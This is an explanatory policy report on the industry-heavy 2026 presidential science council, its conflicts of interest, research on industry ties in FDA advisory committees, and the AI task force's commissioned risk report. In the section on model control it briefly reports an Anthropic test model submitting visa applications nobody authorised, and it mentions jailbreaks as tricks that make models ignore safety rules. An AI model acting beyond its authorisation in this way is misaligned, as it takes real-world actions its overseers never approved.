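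Kratsios made a more substantial argument in an October 2026 *New York Times* interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. According to Donovan's summary in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026), Kratsios said that science was slowing down and that the private sector needed to take a larger part in it. If so, a president would have good reason to hear more from companies. Donovan replies that the evidence for a slowdown is "relatively weak". Even if Kratsios is right, his argument is a better case for appointing the people who run corporate research, as earlier presidents often did, than for appointing chief executives and investors.

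### Advising on rules for their own companies

Jennifer Jones, who directs the Center for Science and Democracy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised the council's members in a statement to the chemistry magazine C&EN, quoted by Rock-Torcivia: "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." She said nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on. The Revolving Door Project predicted that the council would favour policies that raise its members' profits "regardless of the impact on the public and our environment".

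Jones is right about the stakes, since at least 11 of the 13 members have a clear interest in AI policy. The project's prediction is a guess about advice the council had not yet given.

Defenders reply that the appointees know the technology, as Sacks and Kratsios stressed in their praise. They also argue that the council can only make recommendations, though journalists have made this point more clearly than the administration has. AFP, for example, called the council "purely advisory".

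Both replies are true, but they are in tension. Sacks said the council's recommendations would ensure that America wins in AI. If they are that important, their formal status does little to reassure someone worried about bias. Rock-Torcivia adds that recommendations could give "political cover" to executive action, which the council could provide without any legal power.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but dispute whether people with money at stake give worse advice, a question that research on other committees can help to answer. They also have different priorities, with Jones caring more about independence and Sacks more about experience of building the technology. However, a president can learn from executives without giving them a vote. Biden's council heard from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as an invited speaker, and he had no part in approving its advice.

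### Missing expertise

The evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper objected that the council had no biologist and only one university researcher. In a Bluesky post quoted by Scientific American, he wrote that this left the country "unbelievably ill prepared for an age of biotechnology" and that it was "already beginning to lose" the biotechnology race.

Cooper's complaint is hard to dismiss as a biologist's bias toward the field, because Trump's order lists biotechnology among the fields that the United States must dominate. Council member David Friedberg has some knowledge of the business as chief executive of Ohalo, which uses genetic modification to increase crop yields, according to the Revolving Door Project. But he trained in astrophysics, and Ohalo's agricultural work covers very little of biology or medicine.

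The administration had also promised a wider mix of members in January 2025, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the council would bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government". Industry has since received 12 of the 13 seats. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) contrasted the emphasis on AI and quantum technologies with the breadth of earlier councils.

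Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University who served with Su on Biden's council, gave the best outside defence of any of the members. She told *Nature* that John Martinis and Su were "outstanding, both in science and technology". Martinis also has advisory experience. According to the National Academies, he sat on one of its committees that assessed whether quantum computing was feasible. Greene's comment doesn't endorse the other 11 members.

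Several members of the council have research doctorates or belong to the National Academy of Engineering, so the Revolving Door Project overstated when it wrote that the council was "not a group of people with policy chops or technical expertise". The better criticism is that the members' expertise is narrow.

Defenders could also point out that the council had open seats and that the White House had promised more members. Some scientific societies seemed willing to wait. *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026), written for FASEB, a federation of biology societies, noted that Martinis was the only academic scientist "to date" and that the roster would grow. It did not criticise the choices. This defence was reasonable in March, because Trump's first-term council had also started with mostly industry members and later added academics.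 It was weaker by early December, because the White House had apparently appointed nobody else.

New members might not satisfy everyone, because a biologist on the council would make little difference if Trump did not want a biologist's advice. When Trump set up his first-term council in 2019, John Holdren, Obama's former science adviser, told Eos that the president's "apparent interest in inputs from scientists is minimal".

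Some Democrats in Congress appear to see the appointments as part of a wider loss of scientific advice. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to President Trump on NSB Firings* (May 2026), which concerned dismissals from the National Science Board, cited the *Nature* report on the council and an Associated Press report on the removal of a whole vaccine advisory committee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The council's seats, by contrast, were empty when Trump filled them, so he didn't have to dismiss any scientists to make room for executives.

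Critics and defenders disagree mostly about the council's purpose. The order asks it to advise on science as a whole, and twelve technology executives, founders and investors are a poor choice for that job. They would be a plausible group for a council that existed to speed up work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power.

### Workers, consumers and AI safety researchers

The White House said the council would study how new technologies affect the American workforce, yet it appointed nobody from a trade union, a consumer group or an independent AI safety organisation. These groups also took little part in the public debate over the appointments. Scientific American and Taylor quoted scientists and officials but no union leaders, consumer advocates or AI safety researchers. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Revolving Door Project spoke about the public interest in general, and neither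 represents workers.

A union could easily object to some of the members' views. According to the Revolving Door Project, Marc Andreessen has said that "essentially, every large company is overstaffed" and that employers are using AI as an excuse for layoffs. In December 2025, Friedberg called AI a "lightning rod" for misguided populism. He expects AI to spread wealth among its users rather than concentrate it in the largest data-centre companies. In April 2026, however, he described data centres as the modern "temple of the wealthy" and said they had stirred up people who felt left out of progress.

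Either man could be right about the economics, but both have money in technology companies, and neither would lose a job if he were wrong. A labour representative could press them on who pays while workers look for new jobs, and describe what happens in a workplace after an employer installs the software.

The administration replied that American leadership in technology will benefit workers too. The White House said it wanted all Americans to "thrive in the Golden Age of Innovation", and Kratsios named the worker and national leadership as aims in the same sentence. He didn't explain why only employers should advise on the aim concerning workers.

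Defenders don't seem to have pointed out that unions had no seat on Biden's council either, which would be a better argument than the ones they made. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who warned that council that AI could hold down wages, was only a guest speaker. But Biden's council had an economist, a social psychologist and many other members who did not work for companies, and workers were not its stated focus.

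The lack of a safety researcher has become more important since March. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reports that a meeting planned for November was supposed to advise the White House's new AI task force. Several members help build advanced AI or supply its chips. They know a great deal about how it works, but they also have a reason to play down risks that might lead to delays or expensive tests. An independent researcher could challenge them before the council approved its advice.

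Evidence can settle some questions about how AI affects jobs and safety, but whether the people affected should have a vote is a question of values. Someone could accept Andreessen's forecast in full and still believe that workers should help write advice about their future.

### Access without lobbyists

In May 2026 the Revolving Door Project called the council a "vessel" that lets its members lobby for the technology industry "without the need for lobbyist intermediaries", especially in meetings with the president and his closest advisers. Deborah Stine, who worked on the staff of Obama's council, made a similar point more cautiously, telling *Science* that the council's work can bring "direct access and influence at the highest levels of decision-making" (quoted in Rock-Torcivia).

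The law partly supports the project. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, what members say as part of a federal advisory committee's work is not a lobbying contact. But the Act also generally exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their working time for an employer on lobbying. Most chief executives could therefore call the president without registering as lobbyists, whether or not they had a seat on the council.

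Huang already had access to the administration before he joined the council. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called him a "national treasure" and invited him to get in touch whenever he needed the president or the administration. Huang said they had been available "every single time I called". The Revolving Door Project reports this conversation, but it weakens the project's argument, because Huang had little need for a council seat to reach the administration.

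Other executives have visited the White House without having a seat on the council. Technology leaders had lunch there with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson on 29 September 2026, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir and isn't on the council, seems to have been among the guests, since he spoke to CNBC outside the building.

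Senator Elizabeth Warren's criticism of Huang in June also concerned influence he could have had without a council seat. She said he had refused to testify at a hearing while lobbying hard for permission to sell advanced chips to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also said, "In Trump's DC, money talks", and pointed to Nvidia's inauguration gift, Huang's donation to the White House ballroom and his seat on Air Force One.

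A seat probably adds little to Huang's access. It could add more for Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run much smaller companies. Both had attended White House events in 2025, but an invitation to a ceremony provides less access than Lutnick's offer to Huang. Martinis may gain the most because he is a university physicist without a large company behind him.

However, a council seat offers some things that a phone call can't. Members can help write the council's advice, which officials can cite as the view of the president's science advisers. Members may also receive government information, including classified material if they have clearances. A company that wants looser export controls would benefit from a council report in favour of them, even if its chief executive had already made the same case in private.

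The seat also brings restrictions. A member who is a special government employee can't advise on some matters without a waiver, and the council has to keep minutes of its meetings. These rules don't apply to Huang's calls to Lutnick. For Sacks, the move to the council may have reduced his influence. As AI czar, he had direct access to Trump and helped shape policy, according to the story that internetunblock copied.

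How much influence a seat adds depends on whether Trump listens to the council, and he never met his first-term council. But the Revolving Door Project also objects to the administration's closeness to Silicon Valley in general, and many of the group's supporters would presumably dislike Huang's private calls as much as the appointments.

### Criticism from the right

Some of Trump's supporters disliked the appointments, especially Zuckerberg's. Laura Loomer, an activist and longtime ally of the president, called his appointment a "slap in the face to MAGA", according to Mediaite's *Loomer Fumes At Trump Cozying Up to Zuckerberg*. She accused Zuckerberg of removing Trump from Facebook, censoring his supporters and helping to steal an election.

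Facebook did suspend Trump's account in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and restored it in 2023. Zuckerberg also told Congress in 2024 that the Biden administration had been wrong to press the company over its content, and that he regretted not saying so more openly. The claim that the election was stolen is false. But Loomer's main complaint was about accountability, because she thought Trump was rewarding a man he had recently threatened with prison.

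*Trump Appoints Big Tech Elites to New Advisory Board*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, objected to nearly the whole roster. It warned of power in the hands of a "small oligarchic group" that controls the digital systems people depend on. One of its examples was Larry Ellison, who in 2024 praised networks of AI-monitored cameras as a way to ensure citizens' "best behavior". Ellison's remark is a fair reason to question his views on privacy. But the article wrongly treats the council as a decision-making body and ties it to a supposed "Deep State agenda" without good evidence.

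Critics on the left and right both fear that a few rich people have too much power over technology, but they want different remedies. The Revolving Door Project wants stronger regulation and more independent analysis. The New American distrusts government by experts, so replacing the executives with professors would probably not satisfy it.

### Public opinion

AFP reported in March that recent polls showed Americans thought large technology companies had too much influence over policy in Washington, and that people were wary of AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, wrote in an April 2026 memo on polling that Americans of both parties largely supported such regulation, according to the Revolving Door Project. Neither AFP nor the project gives percentages or mentions a poll about the council itself.

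These polls are a problem for Trump even if the council gives good advice. People who think technology companies already have too much influence are unlikely to trust a report on AI rules from Zuckerberg, Huang and Sergey Brin. The same report might persuade more people if it came from a group that also included people from outside the industry.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which made the politics harder for the administration. People vote for many reasons, so the "anti-AI" label for the results in the headline of Rowe's report is too simple. But Democrats plan bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm, according to Sunil. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that week that AI executives should testify under oath. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to compel them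 to testify.

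## What does research show about industry ties on advisory committees?

The best evidence on whether advisers with money at stake give worse advice comes from the drug advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because their members disclose payments from drug companies and vote on the record about particular products. Studies of those votes find a modest bias, mostly among members whose only ties are to the company that makes the drug, but rarely show that it changed a committee's decision.

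Industry ties can also matter before a committee votes. Companies can influence what it hears or which questions it takes up, and the official who appoints its members can choose people who already agree. These effects are harder to measure, but they probably matter more for a council that writes reports by consensus.

### Ties and votes on drug committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, most often consulting work or an investment. At 22% of the meetings, more than half of the committee's members had a conflict. Members had to stay away from a meeting because of a conflict only about 1% of the time.

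The researchers compared the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting, using 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a specific product. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug, and those with a tie to a competitor were about 20% more likely. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were usable for that comparison. That estimate was so imprecise that members with such ties could have been anywhere from 61% less likely to 39% more likely to vote for the drug.

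The result for competitors is odd, because approving a rival's drug would usually hurt the company that had paid the member. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might signal a friendly attitude to the whole industry. The FDA rejected that reading and argued that a conflict of interest should mean voting for one's own interest. It then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (2009), in which Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues extended the data to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and biological products. They found no evidence that a financial interest made members more likely to vote for that interest.

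Neither side was neutral. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the FDA was defending its own committees. But Public Citizen shared its data, and the FDA accepted the original calculations, so they mostly disagreed about how to interpret the votes.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to the maker's competitors. The table shows the odds that members with ties voted for the maker, relative to members without ties. The last column illustrates these odds with a hypothetical vote in which members without ties split evenly.

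| Member's tie | Odds of voting for the drug's maker | Share voting yes if members without ties split 50–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to the maker | 1.49 times as high | About 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could be chance | About 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the maker alone | 4.97 times as high | About 83% |

This is the best evidence that a particular kind of tie is associated with a particular kind of vote, but it doesn't prove that the money caused the vote. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for the drug without being paid.

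A biased vote also matters less if the committee would have reached the same result anyway. When Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without members who had any tie, the vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but the outcome did not change at any of them.

At a well-known 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, however, committee members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting was outside the scope of the voting analysis by Lurie's team because it came after the study period and the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product.

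Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*. The evidence on whether conflicts of interest were associated with members' votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant link.

### What committees hear and what they are asked

The evidence is much stronger for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Gentilini and colleagues found that the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties as for those without. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's maker had flown a speaker to the meeting, and 32 in which a patient group's speaker acknowledged that the group had received money from a company the meeting could affect. Companies could pay for speakers who already agreed with them to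 attend, so they probably didn't need to change anyone's mind.

Patient and consumer representatives can have industry ties too, so adding them to a committee doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The researchers did not test whether these ties affected votes.

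*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, so advisers with industry ties can't be the only reason that companies get favourable decisions. The paper also notes that the wording of similar questions put to committees varied widely and might have influenced votes, but it leaves that effect for future research.

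### Who gets appointed

Political scientists have mostly asked whom advisory committees serve. In 2001 Steven Balla and John Wright linked the committees to Congress's control of federal agencies. If committees mainly served Congress, their members' politics should resemble Congress's.

Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, studied a random sample of 2,500 people who served on federal advisory committees between 1997 and 2017, using campaign donations to place them on a scale from liberal to conservative. The members' politics followed the president's, with no sign that they followed those of Congress. Moving from a president like Barack Obama to one like George W. Bush shifted new appointees to the right by about as much as the gap between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator.

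Only 43% of the sample had donated enough to get a score, so the result may not hold for less political members. The study also measured members' politics, not their ties to industry. Still, it clearly found that presidents of both parties get committees that lean their way, even though the law requires a fair balance of views.

Presidents and their appointees also seem to use committees to get around officials who disagree with them. Feinstein and Hemel found that departments created more policy committees when their permanent staff's politics were further from the president's. Doherty (2013) offers a more benign explanation, that department heads set up expert committees in technical fields because they are a cheaper way to get expertise. Both explanations could be true of the same committee, since a president may want experts and prefer the ones who agree with him.

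Officials who appoint sympathetic advisers may still get advice they don't want. Under President George W. Bush, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Christine Todd Whitman, asked an advisory committee to review the case for a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. The committee supported the agency's permanent staff, and Whitman adopted the stricter limit.

### What companies gain when their executives advise

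Finance researchers use share prices to estimate what access to the government is worth to a company. They compare a share's return around an event with the return they would expect given how the wider market moved, and call the difference an abnormal return.

The closest parallel to the 2026 council is a pair of business councils that Trump set up at the start of his first term. Michael Dell and Elon Musk were both members. Several executives resigned in protest at Trump's positions on immigration, climate change and the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, and he dissolved both councils in August 2017. Bedendo and Siming (2021), in *To Advocate or Not to Advocate*, studied how investors reacted:

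- The shares of seven companies whose chief executives resigned fell by an average of 0.83% more than expected on the day, a combined loss of about $4.5 billion.
- The shares of 19 companies whose executives stayed rose by an average of 0.38% when Trump dissolved the councils.
- When the members were first appointed, companies whose executives later resigned gained 0.57%, while the others gained almost nothing.

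The researchers concluded that investors valued the connection to the president. However, the executives who resigned had also criticised Trump in public, so investors may have feared his anger more than the loss of a seat. The companies whose executives stayed also lost their seats, but their shares rose. On the day of appointment, shares in the 25 companies with usable data rose by an average of only about 0.16%. The study covers so few companies that it is weak evidence that a council seat is worth much in itself.

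Meetings with the president may be worth more. In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found that companies' shares tended to rise around their executives' meetings with senior officials. Afterwards the companies received more government contracts and were more likely to get relief from regulation. A Cato Institute summary puts the average share-price gain at about 0.87% from ten days before a meeting to 40 days after it. Most of the effect came from meetings with the president and his top aides.

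Companies with this kind of access were already larger and spent more on lobbying, so they may have done well for other reasons. But there was no significant gain around cancelled visits, which suggests that the meetings themselves made a difference. If so, the benefit of a council seat depends largely on whether Trump attends its meetings, which he never did in his first term.

Executives who take public office bring their companies larger gains. *Corporate political strategies and firm performance* (Hillman, Zardkoohi and Bierman, 1999) found that having a representative serve in government raised a company's value. *Executives in Politics* found that shares rose 1.4% more than expected within three days of an executive winning a federal election. However, elected officials can vote on laws, while members of the president's council cannot.

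A rise in profits or share prices also doesn't show that the advice was bad for the public. *Federal Advisory Committees and Regulatory Flexibility*, a conference paper with preliminary results, studied a group of small banks that advised regulators. Banks became more profitable when they joined the group, which the paper treats as a sign that even an advisory group can capture its regulators to some degree. Profits also rose at banks with similar loans that weren't in the group, perhaps because the advice led to better rules. But those profits would also have risen if the members had won favours for every bank like theirs.

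### Research on AI policy

There seems to be no AI equivalent of the drug studies, which drew on recorded votes and disclosed ties. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve an industry more than the public, because the technology changes quickly and a few rich companies know far more about it than regulators do. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure regulatory capture.

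*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes undisclosed industry ties in a 2024 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, which called for AI policy based on science and evidence. The 2024 paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI and data companies. Readers might have judged the paper differently if they had known about these ties, but the example doesn't show whether the ties changed the paper's recommendations.

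### How much of this applies to the president's council

The drug studies measure the effect of fairly small ties on people whose main work is usually medicine or research, not on company heads like Jensen Huang. In the early 2000s the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, and by 2009 its limit for a waiver was $50,000. Its committees do include industry representatives, but they can't vote. The FDA's screening isn't fully open, though, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, has recommended that the agency publish how it decides who has a conflict. The effect of industry ties could well be larger for someone who runs an affected company, but no one has measured it.

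Most of the executives on the council work for one company, the kind of tie that Pham-Kanter linked to biased votes. Marc Andreessen, who invests in several competing AI companies, looks more like the members whose votes showed no clear bias. That comparison is reassuring only when the council discusses something that helps one company at another's expense. If it discusses whether to displace state AI laws, competing companies can all gain from the same answer, so his stakes in them don't offset one another. Lurie and colleagues suggested that members might sympathize with the industry as a whole. That made little sense to the FDA for a vote on one drug, but it would be a much more natural worry here.

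The finding that conflicted members did not change outcomes is even harder to apply to the president's council. Drug committees usually had plenty of members without ties, who could outvote the others or would have reached the same decision without them. If everyone with a clear interest in AI policy left the council, at most two of its 13 appointees would remain.

The council's advice is also much broader than a vote on a drug, which probably limits what any one company can gain from it. In an FDA-funded study, *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, Golec and Vernon (2009) examined share prices around 24 drug committee meetings in 2006. The 14 meetings on general topics had no measurable effect on the share prices of the companies involved, and the ten on specific products had mostly weak effects. A general report on American leadership in AI might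 also do little for Nvidia's share price. A recommendation to allow sales of a particular class of chip to China would be closer to a product decision and could matter far more to Nvidia.

The drug studies rely on disagreements between members, which don't appear in consensus reports. If an executive objects to a recommendation in a working group, the other members may soften or drop it, and the final vote would look normal. Outsiders would need drafts and records of the discussion to detect this, and the council's working groups have usually met in private. Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for signs of improper influence in the links between interest-group membership, closed meetings and who had authorised a committee. The worst cases were committees that Congress and agencies had created together, especially some in the agriculture and commerce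 departments. The president's council has a different origin, so that result is weak evidence about it.

The research on appointments applies more directly. Because presidents generally choose advisers who share their politics, the best evidence of industry influence would be a recommendation that helped the members' companies and differed from what the White House had already asked for.

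## What has the council done since the appointments?

The council had made no public recommendation by early December 2026, so there is no advice yet to check for bias toward the members' companies. It doesn't appear to have met either. The administration planned its first meeting for 6 November, more than seven months after the appointments, and then cancelled it.

The council has one large assignment, a report on the risks of AI. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, decided in October to commission it.

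| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 March 2026 | The White House names the first 13 members |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 15 October 2026 | The task force holds its first official meeting and agrees to commission the council's report |
| 6 November 2026 | Planned date of the council's first meeting, which the administration cancelled |
| 3 December 2026 | The task force meets six AI and chip companies |
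| 12 February 2027 | The task force's 120 days end |

### The cancelled meeting

Sunil reported that a Department of Energy spokesperson confirmed in November 2026 that the administration had called off the new council's first meeting. The department's website briefly gave 13 November as the new date, but the department then withdrew it by email. The department announces the council's meetings, and in October 2024 it published a notice of an "open hybrid meeting" of Biden's council, which people could attend in person or online.

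The White House did not respond when asked why it had cancelled the meeting, according to *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Rowe mentioned the cancellation alongside the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Sunil noted that technology shares were falling. Either could have made it awkward to gather Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and the others that Friday, but the timing is the only evidence for both explanations. The White House also knew when it chose the date that the meeting would fall three days after an election.

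The meeting didn't take place, so there are no attendance records, minutes or decisions to examine. According to the announcement, the council would advise the Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear from the news reports how much of the discussion would have been open to the public.

The council probably did not meet later in November. AIP had put the planned meeting among the headlines of its weekly science policy newsletter, so it would probably have done the same for one that took place. Instead, AIP's *The Week of Nov 9, 2026* (2026) led with the return of Congress, *The Week of Nov 16, 2026* (2026) with a nominee to run the National Science Foundation, and *The Week of Nov 30, 2026* (2026) with astronomers' objections to a plan for a million satellites. Working groups can meet in private without public notice, so one may already be working on the risk report.

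Biden's council first met on 28 and 29 September 2021, the same month he named most of its members, according to the White House's *Readout of the First PCAST Meeting* (2021). An American Physical Society (APS) article indicates that Trump's first-term council met within about four months of its first appointments in October 2019.

### No reports or workforce studies

The council seems not to have published any reports, letters or recommendations since March. The full council normally approves its documents at a meeting, and it hasn't met. The same applies to the reviews of federal computing and nanotechnology research that Congress requires from it. Individual members have given the administration plenty of advice in that time, but as company heads and investors.

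The council has also published nothing on American workers, the theme the White House gave it in March, and none of the three areas in its risk report concerns jobs. Another body may now be handling that subject. After the task force's first meeting, its chairman said effects on the workforce and the economy would be reported to the Department of Labor, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

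The 2026 council's only known assignment so far is about security and control, but it could still study workers on its own initiative or at Trump's request. His first-term council took up the subject early, discussing how workers could adapt to technological and economic change, as well as visa rules and how to keep foreign talent in the country.

The Department of Labor may be a better place for a workforce study than a council with no labour economist or trade unionist. But placing the study there makes the White House's original description of the council seem rather inaccurate. David Sacks's description was more accurate. He said in March that he expected recommendations on AI and national security, though he also mentioned jobs.

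### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on Sunday 4 October, the week after he met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Some accounts call it the Super Intelligence Task Force. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the group to future systems.

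Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head it. By its first meeting it had four leaders:

- **Jay Clayton**, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He also runs a working group with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September.
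- **Emil Michael**, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, runs a committee on reporting and response. It will design a way for AI companies to warn the government quickly about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- **Scott Kupor**, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, runs a committee on critical infrastructure.
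- **Andrew Ferguson**, the FTC chairman, runs a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.

As a council member, Zuckerberg is supposed to help advise a task force whose leaders include Ferguson, the head of the agency that took Meta to court.

The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting in Washington on Thursday 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission the council's report. The White House set up the group for 120 days. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI.

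Officials requested the report, so the request is not a sign that the technology industry set the council's agenda. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to choose AI risk as the council's first subject. The members could have far more influence over the report's conclusions than over the choice of subject.

Sacks may have the most influence over the council's report. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a risk study, which is almost certainly that report, since Sacks co-chairs the council. Sacks knows the subject from his year as Trump's AI adviser, but he is also an AI investor and wants the council to promote the president's AI framework. Michael Kratsios, the other co-chair, would have been a more neutral choice because he works full-time for the government.

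### The three areas of risk

The task force wants the report to assess cyberattacks on essential systems, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. The members know much more about computer security and AI models than about biology, but they also have the most at stake in any rules for models.

**Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** Critical infrastructure means the systems a country can't do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals, banks and telephone networks. AI models that are good at finding software flaws can help attackers break into these systems, and can help defenders repair the flaws first. The council would have to judge which side gains more and how the government should protect the most important systems.

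Several members know the systems that need protection. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, Dell makes servers, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard hope to connect power plants to the grid. But none of the 13 is mainly a security specialist, while Biden's council had the head of security for Google's cloud business.

The executives' companies mostly share the public's interest in preventing cyberattacks, because they would lose money and customers if an attack succeeded. They might disagree with the public about who should pay for better protection, or about whether a software company should be liable when an attacker exploits its product.

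Some of this discussion may involve classified information, and Huang would have to miss that part unless the government restored his security clearance.

Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate or careless release of dangerous germs and toxins. A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, an AI model that helps a scientist design a medicine might also help someone design a poison. Assessing this risk requires finding out how much a model adds to what a person could find in a textbook, and which steps would still require laboratory skill.

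The council has no biologist or physician, so it is badly placed to answer those questions. Neither David Friedberg's crop business nor Fred Ehrsam's neurotechnology start-up involves much work on infectious disease. Vaughan Cooper's complaint about the lack of a biologist was fairly general in March, but it became much more specific in October, when the task force asked the council to assess biological risks.

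The gap matters more because none of the task force's three committees appears to focus on biosecurity. Michael's and Kupor's committees can use their own work to check much of what the council writes about hacking or infrastructure, but the council's report may be the main advice the task force gets on biological risks.

Model control is the ability to stop a model from doing things nobody authorised, and accountability concerns who is responsible when that fails. Stan reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The same week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

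Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin have the closest connection to this subject because Meta and Google build advanced models. Both companies would have to follow any new testing requirements, and they would have to pay for harm if the government made developers liable. Marc Andreessen has a similar interest because he invests in AI developers. Nvidia, AMD and Oracle could lose sales if new safety requirements slowed development.

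These members also have reasons not to play down the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have no executive on the council, so members with stakes in Google and Meta would help assess their rivals' models. They might favour requirements that are hard for a rival to meet and easy for their own companies, such as rules based on an incident at Anthropic.

The conflict-of-interest statute could also cause trouble, because Zuckerberg and Brin might need waivers to work on this part of the report. Waivers would let them help write recommendations for their own companies, but without waivers the council would lose the two members whose companies have the most expertise in the subject. The choice would be less stark if the council included a few independent AI researchers.

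### Ways to fill the gaps

Neither the White House nor the task force seems to have announced any biologists, security specialists or independent safety researchers for the report. Gold reports that the task force will engage with the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, throughout its work. These companies can supply test results that nobody else has, but the council already has many members from the technology industry.

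The simplest remedy would be for Trump to appoint new members, such as an infectious disease specialist and a computer security researcher, since he had nine seats to fill. But he doesn't seem to have appointed anyone since March, and a person who joined in January would have only a few weeks to work on the report.

A subcommittee of outside experts, like those on earlier councils, would be quicker. Kelvin Droegemeier, the chair of Trump's first-term council, announced a subcommittee of 20 students, postdoctoral researchers and others early in their careers, the first of its kind, according to APS. Sacks could recruit biologists without giving them seats on the council. They could write most of the biosecurity section, but the council's members would still decide what to approve.

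The government also has technical staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which works on AI safety and could help assess the models. But the centre's independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their help would make the report depend less on the industry's knowledge, but perhaps more on the White House.

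### The time left

The task force's 120 days run from 15 October 2026 to 12 February 2027, and 51 of them had passed by 5 December. None of the accounts gives a separate deadline for the council's report, but the task force would need it by 12 February to use it, unless Trump extended the group's term.

Biden's council took almost six months, from October 2023 to April 2024, to produce the report he had requested on AI in research, and it had held a session on AI before it started. The new council, which has not yet met, would have to cover three difficult subjects in less time. Its staff may well do most of the writing. If the council votes in public with the normal 15 days' notice, the government will have to announce the meeting by 28 January to meet the deadline.

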